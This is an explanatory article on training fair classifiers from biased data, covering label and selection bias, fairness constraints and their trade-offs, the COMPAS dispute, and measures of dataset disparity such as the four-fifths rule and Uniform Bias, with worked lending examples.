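# Training Unbiased Models on Biased Data: Neutrality Constraints, Dataset Audits and Repairs

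## What biased training data is and what a neutrality constraint asks

Banks, employers and public agencies use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview or an audit. Engineers build these models from records of earlier cases. If the people who made those records treated one group worse than another, the model will usually do the same. One remedy is a neutrality constraint, a formal condition that limits how a model's predictions may depend on a sensitive attribute such as sex or ethnicity. Computer scientists have studied such conditions since the late 2000s, mostly under the name "fairness constraints".

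A dispute over student loans shows how past decisions can become training data. Earnest Operations, a US company, began refinancing student loans in 2015. A model scored applicants, but until 2018 the company's underwriters could in practice override it on approval and price, and they had no written policy on when to do so. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the document that settled the case, some applicants with similar finances got different outcomes. In 2019 Earnest also began making new student loans. The office alleges that the company designed the model for these loans, at least in part, to replicate the earlier refinancing decisions. In its announcement, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), the office described the training material as "arbitrary, discretionary human decisions". Earnest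 denied the allegations and paid the settlement.

### How low error reproduces the bias

Most models of this kind come from supervised learning. Each past case is a row of data with features, such as income and credit history, and a label, such as "approved" or "rejected". A learning algorithm looks for a rule that turns features into labels with as few errors as possible on those rows. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in the textbook chapter *Classification*, give the rule with the lowest error that the features allow, known as the Bayes-optimal classifier. It predicts a positive label for a person with features x exactly when

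P(Y = 1 | X = x) > 1/2,

that is, when more than half of the people with those features have a positive label. Real algorithms only approximate this rule, because no dataset covers every combination of features.

The recorded label, Ỹ, may differ from the true label, Y. For example, a lender wants to predict whether an applicant would repay (Y), but its data may instead record whether an underwriter approved the application (Ỹ). Only Ỹ is available for training, so the algorithm minimises error against Ỹ rather than Y.

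*ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that rejects 10% of the applicants from a poor neighbourhood who could repay, and makes no other mistakes. Among applicants from that neighbourhood with a 55% chance of repaying, more than half are good borrowers, so the best rule for predicting the true label (whether they can repay) approves them all. But the lender approved only 0.9 × 55% = 49.5% of them, so the best rule for predicting the recorded label (whether they were approved) rejects them all. The lender turned away one in ten good borrowers, but a model trained on its records would reject everyone at that level of risk, because approving them would raise its error on those records.

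Testing the model on new records from the same source will not expose the problem, because those records contain the same errors. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) shows this in simulations that add increasing amounts of bias to one group's labels and then check whether the model's scores are calibrated, meaning that about 70% of people with a score of 70% have a positive label. For the affected group, the scores stayed calibrated to the recorded label however strong the bias was, but their calibration to the true label worsened as the bias grew. The simulations could measure this because they included both labels, whereas a lender usually has only the recorded one.

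Data has selective labels when the outcome is recorded for only some people. A lender, for example, learns who repays only among the applicants it approved. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes two versions of this problem. In one, the true label exists but hasn't been observed, as when a patient was never tested for a disease. In the other, there is no label to observe, because a loan the bank never made has no repayment history. In both cases, estimating figures for the whole population requires predicting the missing outcomes, and those predictions can be wrong.

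### Label bias, selection bias and measurement bias

Label bias means errors in the recorded labels that affect one group more than others. A loan officer who marks down applicants of one ethnicity produces it directly. It can also arise without a prejudiced official, when the label is a proxy for something harder to observe. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, cite a widely used US health-care algorithm that predicted medical spending as a proxy for medical need. Less had historically been spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so at any given risk score Black patients were on average sicker.

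Favier and colleagues model label bias as a random flip whose probability depends only on the person's group and true label. Let u be the chance that someone in group a with a positive true label gets a negative recorded one, and v the chance of the opposite error. Then

P(Ỹ = 1 | x, a) = (1 − u) · P(Y = 1 | x, a) + v · P(Y = 0 | x, a).

In the neighbourhood example, u = 0.1 and v = 0. Unearned favours for a privileged group fit the same formula with a positive v. The paper calls its assumption a simplification. The assumption is strong because a loan officer may react to an accent or a street name rather than to group membership itself.

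Selection bias occurs when people enter the dataset at rates that depend on their group, their label or both. In lending, for example, some adults have no credit record for a model to learn from. *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara and Luce, 2025) estimates that 2.7% of US adults, about 7 million people, had no record in December 2020. Another 9.8% had a record too thin or too old to score. According to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator, reported in 2015 that Black and Hispanic consumers were more likely than White or Asian consumers to have no record or one that could not be scored. The size of that gap is now less certain, because the 2025 correction lowered the estimate of adults without a record in 2010 from 11.0% to 5.8% and gave no new breakdown by group.

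Selection does more damage when it depends on the label as well. Favier and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. The data behind its risk model relied heavily on tips from citizens, who may well have reported foreign nationals more readily than Dutch neighbours who did the same thing. In Favier and colleagues' model, this kind of selection multiplies the odds of a positive label within each group by a constant. The constant is the rate at which positive cases enter the data divided by the rate at which negative cases do. Suppose that 10% of a group's claimants commit fraud, and that they are three times as likely to enter the data through tips as claimants who don't. The true odds of 1 to 9 become 3 to 9, so the fraud rate in the data is 25%.

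Measurement bias occurs when the features describe one group less accurately or less favourably than another. Adriaensen and colleagues give the example of a lender that uses "days worked in the past three years" to gauge job stability. The figure is correct for everyone, but it understates the job stability of women who took maternity leave.

Features can also be noisier for one group without being biased for or against it. Blattner and Nelson, in *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), found that widely used US credit scores predicted default less well for minority and low-income borrowers, by 7–9% on a standard measure of how well a score ranks defaulters as riskier than non-defaulters. Using an economic model, they estimate that minority consumers' scores are about twice as noisy as other consumers' and that this difference explains about half of the estimated disparities in credit access. More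 advanced machine-learning models showed the same pattern. Blattner and Nelson trace it mainly to the credit reports themselves, so a better algorithm would do little to help a lender with this problem.

### Why deleting the sensitive attribute fails

The obvious fix is to remove the column for sex or ethnicity before training. In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2011) tested this on four datasets by training a decision tree with and without that column and measuring the gap between the two groups' rates of positive predictions.

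| Dataset | Gap with the attribute | Gap without it |
|---|---|---|
| German credit | 11.09% | 9.32% |
| US census income | 16.48% | 16.65% |
| US communities and crime | 40.14% | 38.07% |
| Dutch census 2001 | 34.91% | 17.92% |

Deletion halved the gap between men and women in the Dutch census, where the task was to predict who holds a high-level job. In the other three datasets the gap changed little, growing slightly in the US census. Kamiran and Calders call the persistence of such gaps after deletion the redlining effect, after the practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods, which can shut out an ethnic group without anyone mentioning ethnicity.

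This happens because other features carry the same information. A single feature, such as a postcode, can carry a lot of it. Earnest's refinancing model used the average loan default rate of the applicant's school as an input, which describes the school rather than the applicant. The Attorney General's office alleges that using this rate penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones.

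Many features that are each weakly correlated with group membership can also reveal it when combined. *Classification* gives the example of visiting Pinterest, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States. Suppose two groups of equal size differ by a tenth of a standard deviation on each of many independent, normally distributed features. One such feature identifies a person's group correctly 52% of the time, a hundred together 69%, and a thousand 94%. A model with a rich enough set of features can therefore infer the deleted column and make essentially the same predictions as before.

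Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested how much this matters compared with other defects in the data. They deliberately damaged the training data in seven datasets, five of tables and two of medical images. They removed up to all of the disadvantaged group's members, flipped up to all of its positive labels to negative, and made the remaining features better or worse at revealing the group. They then evaluated the models on test data without the added damage. Underrepresentation did less harm than the literature led them to expect, and label bias combined with strong proxies did far more.

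A plausible reason is that removing members of a group at random leaves fewer examples but does not change how features relate to labels within the group. Flipped labels do change that relation, and proxies let the model identify members of the group and lower their predictions. The test data, which the authors call unbiased, is free of the bias they injected but still contains any errors in the original labels.

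### The problem as posed in 2009

If the column cannot simply go, the requirement has to apply to the predictions. Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy put it that way in *Building classifiers with independency constraints* (2009): find an accurate model whose predictions are independent of a given binary attribute. With Ŷ for the prediction and A for the sensitive attribute, independence means

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b),

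so both groups receive positive predictions at the same rate. This is statistical parity, and researchers have since proposed many other constraints.

The 2009 paper gives two motives for the constraint, and Kamiran and Calders later added a third:

- **Biased past decisions.** An employment bureau wants to automate the matching of candidates to jobs, but its records come from companies that favoured white men for senior posts.
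- **Sources that label differently.** Several researchers survey patients in different regions, and one of them is quicker than the others to write down "anxious". A model trained on the pooled answers would conclude that the patients in that region are more anxious.
- **The attribute as a proxy for something unmeasured.** Whether a borrower's family could help with the mortgage after a job loss matters to a bank, which cannot easily observe it. If family support varies with ethnicity, ethnicity improves the bank's predictions.

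The constraint affects accuracy differently in these cases. With prejudiced employers or inconsistent surveyors, the labels are wrong, and a model forced away from them may come closer to the truth. In the mortgage case, the labels are right and ignoring ethnicity makes the bank's forecasts worse, so the argument for doing so is legal and ethical. Kamiran and Calders accept this loss of accuracy, noting that anti-discrimination law forbids such profiling even when it is profitable.

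They also scored every model against the recorded labels, and conceded that this is debatable when a biased process produced those labels. They argued that any other standard requires assumptions about which labels are wrong, and would favour whichever method was built on the same ones. As a result, their experiments cannot show whether a constrained model predicts the truth any better.

Favier and colleagues openly assume an unobservable fair world, treat the dataset as a distorted sample of it, and judge a model by its accuracy in that world. By that standard, equal rates are not enough. In the health-care example, a hospital could raise the share of Black patients marked as high-need to match the share of white patients and still mark the wrong people. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) raises the related objection that most constraints equalise predictions across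 groups but treat the training data as accurate, so they leave labelling mistakes in place.

### Where to intervene, and in what order

Engineers can impose a constraint at three stages. They can change the data before training, for instance by relabelling or reweighting examples. They can change the training itself by adding a penalty for violating the constraint. Or they can adjust the finished model, for example by giving each group its own cut-off score. These stages overlap in practice. The online textbook chapter *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning* notes that resampling the data belongs partly to each of the first two.

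Favier and colleagues describe the usual workflow as choosing a fairness measure, minimising it, and declaring the model fair. A more careful workflow also starts with choosing a constraint, but the next steps are to measure the disparity in the data and investigate its cause before changing the data or the model, because flipped labels, skewed selection and poor features need different repairs. The last step is to test the result, ideally against labels more trustworthy than those used in training.

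Checking a model for bias before launch may not be enough, as Amsterdam's experience shows. From 2021 the city tried to build a fair model for detecting welfare fraud, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025). Early tests showed bias, and the city revised the model. Some biases remained in a live pilot, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system.

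## Choosing the neutrality constraint

A model that satisfies one neutrality constraint often violates another. For example, a lender's model decides on 100 applicants from each of two groups, a and b. In group a, 50 applicants would repay a loan, and in group b only 20, so the base rates are 50% and 20%. We assume for now that the lender knows these true labels.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
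| Approved, would repay | 40 | 16 |
| Approved, would default | 10 | 16 |
| Rejected, would repay | 10 | 4 |
| Rejected, would default | 40 | 64 |
| Approval rate among all applicants | 50% | 32% |
| Approval rate among those who would repay | 80% | 80% |
| Approval rate among those who would default | 20% | 20% |
| Share of approved applicants who would repay | 80% | 50% |

### Equal rates, overall or within a category

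Statistical parity, the constraint from the 2009 paper, requires equal rates of positive predictions. The lender's model violates it by approving 50% of group a and 32% of group b. The lender could raise group b's rate to 50%, but only 20 people in that group would repay, so at least 30 of the 50 approved would default. Even a model that predicted every outcome correctly would violate parity, because it would approve 50 people in group a and 20 in group b. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) make this objection in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* and add that parity doesn't restrict who gets the loans within a group. A lender could choose carefully in group a and at random in group b, and still satisfy parity if the approval rates matched. This can happen unintentionally if the training data contains few members of group b.

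Conditional parity allows differences that an admissible feature explains. With E for that feature, it requires equal rates among people who share the same value of E:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, E = e) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, E = e) for every e.

Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, describe a hypothetical university that receives 1,000 applications from men and 1,000 from women. Medicine accepts 20% of applicants of either sex, and computer science accepts 40%. Because 80% of the women apply to medicine and 80% of the men to computer science, the university accepts 36% of men and only 24% of women. Its admissions satisfy parity conditional on programme but violate statistical parity. Equalising the overall rates would mean favouring women within the programmes.

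In another version of the example, each programme accepts men at a rate 10 points higher than women: 25% against 15% in medicine, and 45% against 35% in computer science. The overall gap is 22 points. How much of it the choice of programme explains depends on the rate at which each programme would have accepted people without bias, which nobody has observed. Žliobaitė and colleagues use the average of the men's and women's rates, 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science. That gives an explained gap of 12 points and leaves 10 points of discrimination. Using the programmes' actual overall rates, 17% and 43%, would raise the explained gap to 15.6 points. They reject those rates because medicine's is low partly due to its unfair treatment of women, who make up most of its applicants.

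The result also depends on which feature counts as an explanation. Žliobaitė and colleagues leave that choice to the law or to experts in the field. They suggest that working hours may justify a difference in pay between men and women, but that a column recording "husband" or "wife" is too closely tied to sex to do so.

### Equal error rates and calibrated scores

Equal opportunity compares only people with a positive true label:

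P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b).

Equal opportunity holds in the table because the model approves 80% of the people who would repay in each group. Equalized odds also requires equal approval rates among people who would default (Y = 0). The model meets this requirement too, since it approves 20% of them in each group. Hardt and colleagues proposed both constraints and designed them so that a perfectly accurate model always satisfies them.

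Calibration within groups applies to scores rather than yes-or-no decisions. For a model that gives each person a score S between 0 and 1, it requires

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = b) = s.

A given score must therefore correspond to the same chance of a positive label in either group. The nearest counterpart for decisions is predictive parity, which requires the same share of approved applicants to repay in every group. The lender's model fails it because 80% of approved applicants repay in group a and only 50% in group b. A loan officer who knew these figures would have a reason to trust approvals less for applicants from group b.

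*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) points out that a calibrated score can still violate predictive parity once the lender applies a cut-off. If most approved applicants score 0.9 in one group and 0.6 in the other, the two groups will repay at different rates. The literature often sorts these constraints into families. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) puts statistical parity under "independence", equal opportunity and equalized odds under "separation", and predictive parity under "sufficiency".

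The constraints also differ in cost. Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 to calculate the profit under each constraint for a lender that makes money on anyone with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. A single cut-off for all races earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and statistical parity 69.8%. Equalized odds cost more than equal opportunity because the lender has to classify every group as inaccurately as the group for which the scores are least accurate. The calculation relies on the recorded defaults being correct.

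### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

The lender cannot repair the failure of predictive parity by building a slightly better model. Let p be a group's base rate, TPR the approval rate among those who would repay, and FPR the approval rate among those who would default. As a share of all applicants in the group, approved repayers make up TPR × p and approved defaulters FPR × (1 − p). Dividing one by the other gives

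odds that an approved applicant repays = (TPR / FPR) × p / (1 − p),

which is a rearrangement of an identity in Chouldechova's paper. In the table, TPR / FPR is 4 for both groups. Group a starts with odds of 1 to 1 and ends with 4 to 1, or 80%. Group b starts with 1 to 4 and ends with 1 to 1, or 50%. Equal error rates multiply both groups' odds by the same factor, so groups with different base rates must end up with different odds.

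To raise the share of approved applicants in group b who repay to 80% while still approving 16 of its repayers, the lender could approve only 4 of its 80 defaulters. That is 5% of defaulters, compared with 20% in group a, so equalized odds would fail. According to *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022), the two constraints can hold together only if the base rates are equal or the model makes no false positives.

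Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They combine calibration with a balance requirement: people who would repay must have the same average score in both groups, and so must people who would default. Call these averages m₁ and m₀. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

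p = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀

must hold for each group. With two different values of p, the only solution is m₁ = 1 and m₀ = 0, which means perfect prediction. Loosening the constraints a little does not help much. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a score can come close to meeting all of them only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

This conflict was behind a public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether US defendants will reoffend. Here a positive prediction is a high-risk rating, which is bad for the defendant. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that Black and white defendants with a high-risk rating had a similar chance of reoffending.

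Chouldechova analysed the same data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and confirmed both findings. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so a tool with predictive parity had to have unequal error rates. If the tool had kept predictive parity while lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to that for white defendants, it would have missed about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended. She suggests that giving up predictive parity may sometimes be better.

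### Neutrality towards a viewpoint

To check any of these constraints, an organisation has to know who belongs to which group, and many do not collect data on ethnicity. Fukuchi, Sakuma and Kamishima (2013), in *Classification with Viewpoint Neutralization*, replaced the sensitive attribute with a "viewpoint" V, which a separate model can predict from the same features. They call a model η-neutral (η is the Greek letter eta) if, for every viewpoint value v and every prediction y,

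P(V = v, Ŷ = y) / [P(V = v) × P(Ŷ = y)] ≤ 1 + η.

The ratio compares how often v and y occur together with how often they would if they were independent. Setting η to 0 requires full independence, which is statistical parity when the viewpoint is group membership. In the lending example, approved members of group a have the highest ratio. They make up 25% of all applicants, but would make up 0.5 × 0.41 = 20.5% under independence. The ratio is 1.22, so the model is η-neutral for any η of about 0.22 or more.

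This definition limits the dependence in the most dependent pair of values, while some older measures average the dependence over all pairs. In tests on US census data, a method that reduced the average dependence between predictions and sex increased the dependence in the most dependent pair.

Fukuchi and colleagues also tested what happens when the training data contains predictions of people's sex instead of their actual sex. Two older methods then did almost nothing to reduce the dependence on actual sex. η-neutral logistic regression still reduced it, and in most settings lost less than 5 points of accuracy. When actual sex was available, one of the older methods did better. The constraint applies to the predicted viewpoint (here, sex), so its value depends on how accurate those predictions are. The model that predicted sex was right for 84% of people in the US data and 67% in Dutch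 census data. A later paper, *Prediction with Model-Based Neutrality* (Fukuchi, Kamishima and Sakuma, 2015), extends the method to linear regression, which predicts numbers rather than categories.

A viewpoint need not be a legally protected characteristic. Fukuchi and Sakuma (2015), in *Neutralized Empirical Risk Minimization with Generalization Neutrality Bound*, give the example of a news service that can infer readers' opinions on nuclear power and does not want its recommendations to follow them. They measure neutrality as the absolute difference between how often prediction and viewpoint agree and how often they disagree, and prove an upper bound on it for people outside the training data. This measure can differ from statistical parity when groups differ in size. Suppose 90% of applicants belong to group a and a lender approves 80% of each group, so parity holds exactly. If "approved"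 and "group a" count as agreement, the two agree for 74% of people and disagree for 26%, so the measure is 0.48 instead of zero.

### Limiting the routes of influence

Equal rates can also hide how an organisation reached its decisions. *Capuchin* (Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) describes a college whose two departments select students by their hobbies, which differ between men and women. Department A admits 80% of its male applicants and 20% of its female applicants, and department B does the reverse. Most men apply to B and most women to A, so the college admits 32% of each sex and satisfies statistical parity, even though both departments discriminate.

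Conditional parity would flag this college, but it can also wrongly flag a college that doesn't discriminate. Suppose half of the men and half of the women who apply to another college are qualified, and both departments admit exactly the qualified applicants. Qualified and unqualified men each split evenly between the departments. Out of 100 women, 40 of the 50 qualified and 10 of the 50 unqualified apply to department A. Department A then admits 80% of its female applicants and 50% of its male applicants, although sex plays no part in its decisions.

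Causal constraints deal with such cases by asking what would happen if the attribute changed. Salimi and colleagues divide the features into admissible ones, through which the attribute may influence the prediction, and inadmissible ones. Write do(A = a) for setting the attribute to a by intervention, as opposed to observing it, and let K be a set of other features. A model is K-fair if

P(Ŷ = y | do(A = a), do(K = k)) = P(Ŷ = y | do(A = b), do(K = k))

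for every prediction y and every way k of fixing the features in K. It satisfies justifiable fairness if this holds for every K that includes all the admissible features. A model meets the condition whenever every causal path from the attribute to the prediction passes through an admissible feature. With department as the only admissible feature, the college that selects by hobbies fails, because sex affects admission through hobbies. The college that admits the qualified passes.

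*Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) notes that this definition does not require a full causal model, only the ability to tell admissible features from inadmissible ones. Even that can be difficult. Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2026), in *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space*, give the example of a postcode in a loan application, which may stand in for race but may also show that the applicant lives in a town whose one large factory is about to close. The lender loses that warning if it treats postcodes as inadmissible, but admitting them can let race influence the decision.

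### What biased labels do to the test

So far the lender has known who would repay. In practice it only has recorded labels, and must use them to check equal opportunity, equalized odds and calibration. If those labels are biased, the check may give the wrong answer.

Suppose the labels in the table came from underwriters who judged 20 people in group b to be good risks. Actually, 50 would repay, the same number as in group a, and the underwriters misjudged the other 30. The model still satisfies equalized odds on the recorded labels, but it approves only 32 people in group b. Even if all 32 would repay, the model would be approving 64% of the group's good borrowers, compared with 80% in group a. This violates equal opportunity, and we can't detect the violation by comparing the model's decisions with the recorded labels.

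A perfect model would approve 50 people in each group. According to the records, it would approve 30 of the 80 bad risks in group b, or 37.5%, and none in group a. Only 40% of its approvals in group b would be recorded as good risks, compared with 100% in group a. It would fail both equalized odds and predictive parity, even though every decision is correct, because some of group b's labels are wrong.

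Equal opportunity is more robust when the underwriters mislabel good borrowers in group b at random and never label a bad borrower as good. The borrowers labelled good are then a representative sample of all good borrowers in the group, so the approval rate among them is correct. Some theorems about recovering the unbiased model rely on this. The table does not fit this condition, because the model approves 80% of the correctly labelled good borrowers in group b but at most 16 of the 30 mislabelled ones. The model must be detecting some difference between them, perhaps because the underwriters marked down people from certain streets.

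Chouldechova acknowledges the same problem in the COMPAS data. The aim is to predict who will reoffend, but many offenders are never caught. In the statistics she cites, US police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often than from another, comparing the groups' error rates may be misleading.

Label bias cannot distort a test of statistical parity, because the test uses no labels. Selection bias can still distort it if the people in the data differ from later applicants. The lender also has to justify the assumption that approval rates should be equal across groups.

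### What each constraint assumes about the world

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler et al., 2016) describes two assumptions that people make about data like this. The first, "what you see is what you get", is that the recorded labels are essentially accurate. The second, "we're all equal", is that the groups do not differ in the true label, so any gap in the records comes from bias. The table fits either assumption, because it does not show whether 20 or 50 members of group b would repay.

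Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, use these assumptions to choose between constraints. They require that the gap between two groups' rates of positive predictions not exceed the gap between the groups' true base rates. If those base rates are equal, the permitted gap is zero, so the model must satisfy statistical parity.

If the records are accurate, equalized odds is enough. A group's approval rate is TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p), where p is its base rate. When TPR and FPR are the same for both groups, the gap in approval rates is (TPR − FPR) times the gap in base rates, so it cannot exceed the gap in base rates. In the table, the gap in approval rates is 0.6 × 30 = 18 points.

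Predictive parity gives no such protection. The lender could keep approving 50 people in group a, of whom 40 repay, and approve only 5 in group b, of whom 4 repay. In both groups, 80% of approved applicants would repay, but the approval rates would differ by 45 percentage points.

Yeom and Tschantz doubt that either assumption is often true, and they propose intermediate assumptions with a parameter for how strongly the records are biased against a group. For example, if 35 members of group b would repay, their requirement would permit a gap of 15 points. This is more realistic, but someone has to estimate the size of the bias, and the biased records alone are not enough to do that.

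Statistical parity can also rest on a policy goal instead of a belief about base rates. Chouldechova considers it well suited to hiring and admissions, where an institution may want or be legally required to select equal proportions from each group. She finds it hard to justify for predicting crime.

### Why a formula cannot settle the choice

Choosing a constraint would require judgement even if the labels were correct. Hardt and colleagues construct two situations to show this. In the first, repayment rates differ between groups, and the lender sees an applicant's financial activity, which is related to the group only through repayment. The most accurate score combines financial activity with extra points for belonging to the group that repays more often. In the second, repayment depends only on wealth, which differs between groups, and the most accurate score is wealth alone.

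Many people would object to the extra points but accept the use of wealth. However, group, outcome and score have the same joint distribution in both situations, so no constraint that uses only these three can distinguish the two situations. Both scores violate equalized odds, and to satisfy it in the wealth example, the lender would have to deduct points from members of the wealthier group. Justifiable fairness can distinguish the two cases, but only after someone has decided that wealth is admissible.

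Group constraints can also conflict with treating similar people alike. Benítez-Peña and colleagues point out that if a lender uses separate cut-offs to equalise approval rates between groups, two applicants with the same finances may get different decisions. Raghavan (2024), in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, attributes part of the difficulty to the word "fair", which "has no precise meaning". A lender that picks a constraint because it is easy to compute, or because its model already satisfies it, is still deciding which labels to trust and which differences to accept.

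Hardt and colleagues treat a violation of their criterion as a reason to look more closely, but they do not regard meeting it as proof of fairness. Yeom and Tschantz go further and decline to offer an algorithm that enforces their requirement, since that would be "treating the symptom rather than the cause". They want developers to find out whether a violation comes from the learning algorithm, from labels that do not match what the model should predict, or from poor features.

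## Measuring disparity in a dataset

Before looking for the cause of a disparity, developers need to know how large it is and whom it affects. A first audit needs little more than the records themselves:

1. Choose the groups to compare and the outcome that counts as positive.
2. Count the people in each group with each outcome.
3. Calculate one or more measures of disparity from those counts.
4. Work out how much of the gap could be due to chance.
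5. Repeat the comparison inside smaller groups, such as women of one ethnicity.
6. Check whether the data has too few people from any group.

Researchers more often measure disparity in a model's predictions than in its training data. Of the 341 publications covered by the survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), 136 used the difference between groups' rates of positive predictions and 60 used the ratio. Only 6 used the difference between groups' rates of positive labels in the dataset.

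### Four measures on the Adult data

The Adult dataset contains US census income data, and its label is whether a person's recorded income is above $50,000. Kamiran and Calders used it to test deleting the sensitive attribute.

| | Women | Men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above $50,000 | 1,179 | 6,662 | 7,841 |
| $50,000 or below | 9,592 | 15,128 | 24,720 |
| Total | 10,771 | 21,790 | 32,561 |
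| Share above $50,000 | 10.9% | 30.6% | 24.1% |

The mean difference subtracts one group's rate from the other's, and the impact ratio divides one rate by the other. The odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's, where odds are the number of people above the line for each person below it. Scarone, Viola and colleagues (2025) proposed Uniform Bias in *A Principled Approach for Data Bias Mitigation*. It compares a group with everyone instead of with the other group, and equals 1 minus the ratio of the group's rate to the overall rate.

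| Measure | Calculation | Result | Value if rates are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 30.57% − 10.95% | 19.6 points | 0 |
| Impact ratio | 10.95 / 30.57 | 0.36 | 1 |
| Odds ratio | (6,662 / 15,128) / (1,179 / 9,592) | 3.58 | 1 |
| Uniform Bias | 1 − 10.95 / 24.08 | 0.55 | 0 |

All four measures show a large gap here, but they can rank two datasets differently. In an example that Scarone and colleagues reproduce from earlier work on hiring statistics, an employer hires 50.5% of one group and 45.5% of another, so the mean difference is 5 points and the impact ratio is 0.90. If the rates are 10.5% and 5.5%, the difference is still 5 points but the ratio falls to 0.52. *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (2026) ranked published algorithms by the difference between groups, by the ratio and by a measure based on sample sizes, and found similar disagreements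 among the rankings.

Žliobaitė (2015), in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, advises against ratios. She generated datasets with a known amount of discrimination and checked how well each measure recovered it. When positive labels were rare, the ratios could indicate severe discrimination in data that had almost none. She prefers the normalised difference, which divides the mean difference by the largest gap possible with the same groups and the same number of positive labels. In the Adult data, the gap would be largest if all 7,841 high earners were men. Then 36.0% of men and no women would be high earners, so the normalised difference is 19.6 / 36.0, or 0.55.

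Her result depends on how she added the discrimination. Ratios are still useful because they show relative chances. An applicant whose group is hired at 5.5% instead of 10.5% has about half the chance of a job, which the 5-point difference alone does not show.

### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule turns the impact ratio into a test. It flags a hiring procedure if any group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. In the example above, it would flag the employer hiring at 10.5% and 5.5% but not the one hiring at 50.5% and 45.5%. The rule applies to selection rates. If it were applied to rejection rates, the first employer would not be flagged, because its rejection rates are 89.5% and 94.5%, a ratio of 0.95.

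The rule also ignores sample size. If an employer hires 5 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.8 and the employer passes. If it hires one fewer woman, the ratio drops to 0.6 and it fails.

US agencies and courts have long used the rule, which appears in the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that these guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces that law, has since sent the White House a proposal to withdraw them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The calculation remains useful even if the guidelines are withdrawn. The law firm Ogletree Deakins describes comparing outcomes across groups as a statistical method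 rather than a legal theory, and notes that data can also help prove intentional discrimination.

### Is Uniform Bias a better measure?

Scarone and colleagues argue that the impact ratio and the mean difference miss important differences between datasets. They construct a series of datasets of 1,000 people, varying only the sizes of the groups. In each dataset, 20% of a protected group and 80% of everyone else have a positive label. The table shows the two extremes, with women as the protected group. The normalised differences and the men's figures can be calculated from the same counts.

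| | 995 women, 5 men | 5 women, 995 men |
|---|---|---|
| Women with a positive label | 199 (20%) | 1 (20%) |
| Men with a positive label | 4 (80%) | 796 (80%) |
| Overall rate | 20.3% | 79.7% |
| Impact ratio | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mean difference | 60 points | 60 points |
| Normalised difference | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Uniform Bias for women | 1.5% | 75% |
| Uniform Bias for men | −294% | −0.4% |

According to Scarone's AIhub summary, *A principled approach for data bias mitigation* (2026), women get nearly as many loans as they should in the dataset with a Uniform Bias of 1.5%, but only a quarter as many as they should in the dataset with a Uniform Bias of 75%.

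But in both datasets, a woman's chance of a favourable decision is a quarter of a man's. Uniform Bias is low in the dataset with 995 women because women are nearly the whole population, so the overall rate is almost the same as theirs. In their examples, Scarone and colleagues treat a Uniform Bias of less than 10% as acceptable. By that standard, a society in which a tiny elite received most of the favourable decisions could pass an audit of the majority. To detect the problem, an auditor would also have to calculate Uniform Bias for the elite, which is −294% for the men in this dataset.

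Uniform Bias measures how far a group is from its proportional share of the positive labels, assuming the total number of positive labels stays fixed. In the Adult data, women's proportional share would be 2,594 high earners, and the actual count of 1,179 is 55% below that. Raising the women's count to 2,594 without changing the total would require 1,415 fewer high-earning men. If the men's figures stayed the same instead, the overall rate of high earners would rise to 28.4%, and the women's rate would still be below it.

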